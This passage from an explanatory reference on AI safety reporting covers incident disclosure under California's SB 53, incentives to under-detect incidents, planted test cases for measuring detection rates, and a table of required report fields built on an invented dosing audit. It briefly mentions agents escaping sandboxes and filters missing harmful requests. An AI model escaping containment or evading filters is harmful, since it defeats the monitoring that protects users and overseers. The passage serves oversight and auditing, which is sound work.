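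This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a conversation about a rare illness in a small town can identify someone without a name. Some traffic may have to stay closed. The honest course is then to publish its size and show how much it could matter. If a tenth of all conversations are closed, the rate in the rest is 25 per 100,000 and the closed tenth might be ten times as bad, the overall rate could be as high as

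0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 250 = 47.5 per 100,000

**Trade secrets and security.** Under SB 53, developers can black out parts of the documents they must publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. California's legislature exempted incident reports from public access because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

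Some of these concerns are justified. A detailed account of how an agent got out of its sandbox could help others repeat it, and criminals would like to know which requests a filter misses. But a rate of misbehaviour reveals very little about how a company trains its models. Exact traffic figures may be commercially sensitive, so a company could give them to the auditor and publish rounded ones. If an incident involves a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, the developer can announce the incident promptly and leave out the technical details until the weakness is fixed.

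Companies have an incentive to search their logs less carefully, because a company that searches well can look worse than a careless rival. If company A has 100 serious cases and catches 90% of them, while company B has 200 and catches 30%, A reports 90 cases and B reports 60. Legal deadlines that start when a company discovers a case strengthen this incentive, because a company that discovers nothing has no deadline to meet.

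Planted cases are the best remedy, because they measure how hard a company is looking. With its detection rate published next to its count, each company's true total is easy to estimate:

A: 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 cases

B: 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200 cases

Regulators could also set a minimum detection rate and punish late or missing reports more severely than the incidents themselves. Aviation's confidential reporting system relies on a similar bargain. Developers might still train their graders specifically to catch planted cases, so the auditor would have to change the cases regularly and keep them secret.

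### What a verifiable safety report must state

The following list is this reference's own synthesis, not a legal requirement. It contains the minimum an outsider needs to check a published rate and compare it with another. The examples continue the invented audit.

| What to state | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | Names a dose for a child without asking for the weight | The company can narrow the definition when results are bad |
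| Exposure | 800 million conversations, 10 million of them about a child's dose | Nobody can turn the count into a rate |
| Traffic left out | 20 million conversations that users deleted before the count | The worst uses may be missing |
| Detection rate | 60% of 300 planted cases (95% interval 54% to 66%) | A careless company looks safe |
| Uncertainty | 25 per 100,000 in consumer chats (95% interval 22 to 29) | Chance looks like progress |
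| Severity | 3% of the doses were too high; number of sick children unknown | A harmless slip counts as much as a poisoning |
| Affected groups | 40% of cases concerned children under two | A low average hides a high risk for a few |
| Model version | Version 4.2 with its standard filter, July to September | Readers apply the figure to a different system |
| Delays | First case on 3 July, discovery 48 days later, public notice 16 days after that | Recent months look safer than they were |

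OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 already meets several of these requirements. It names the versions, describes the kinds of misbehaviour, gives the number of conversations and lists most of the traffic it left out. Its most important omission is a detection rate in real traffic, measured by someone who doesn't work for OpenAI.
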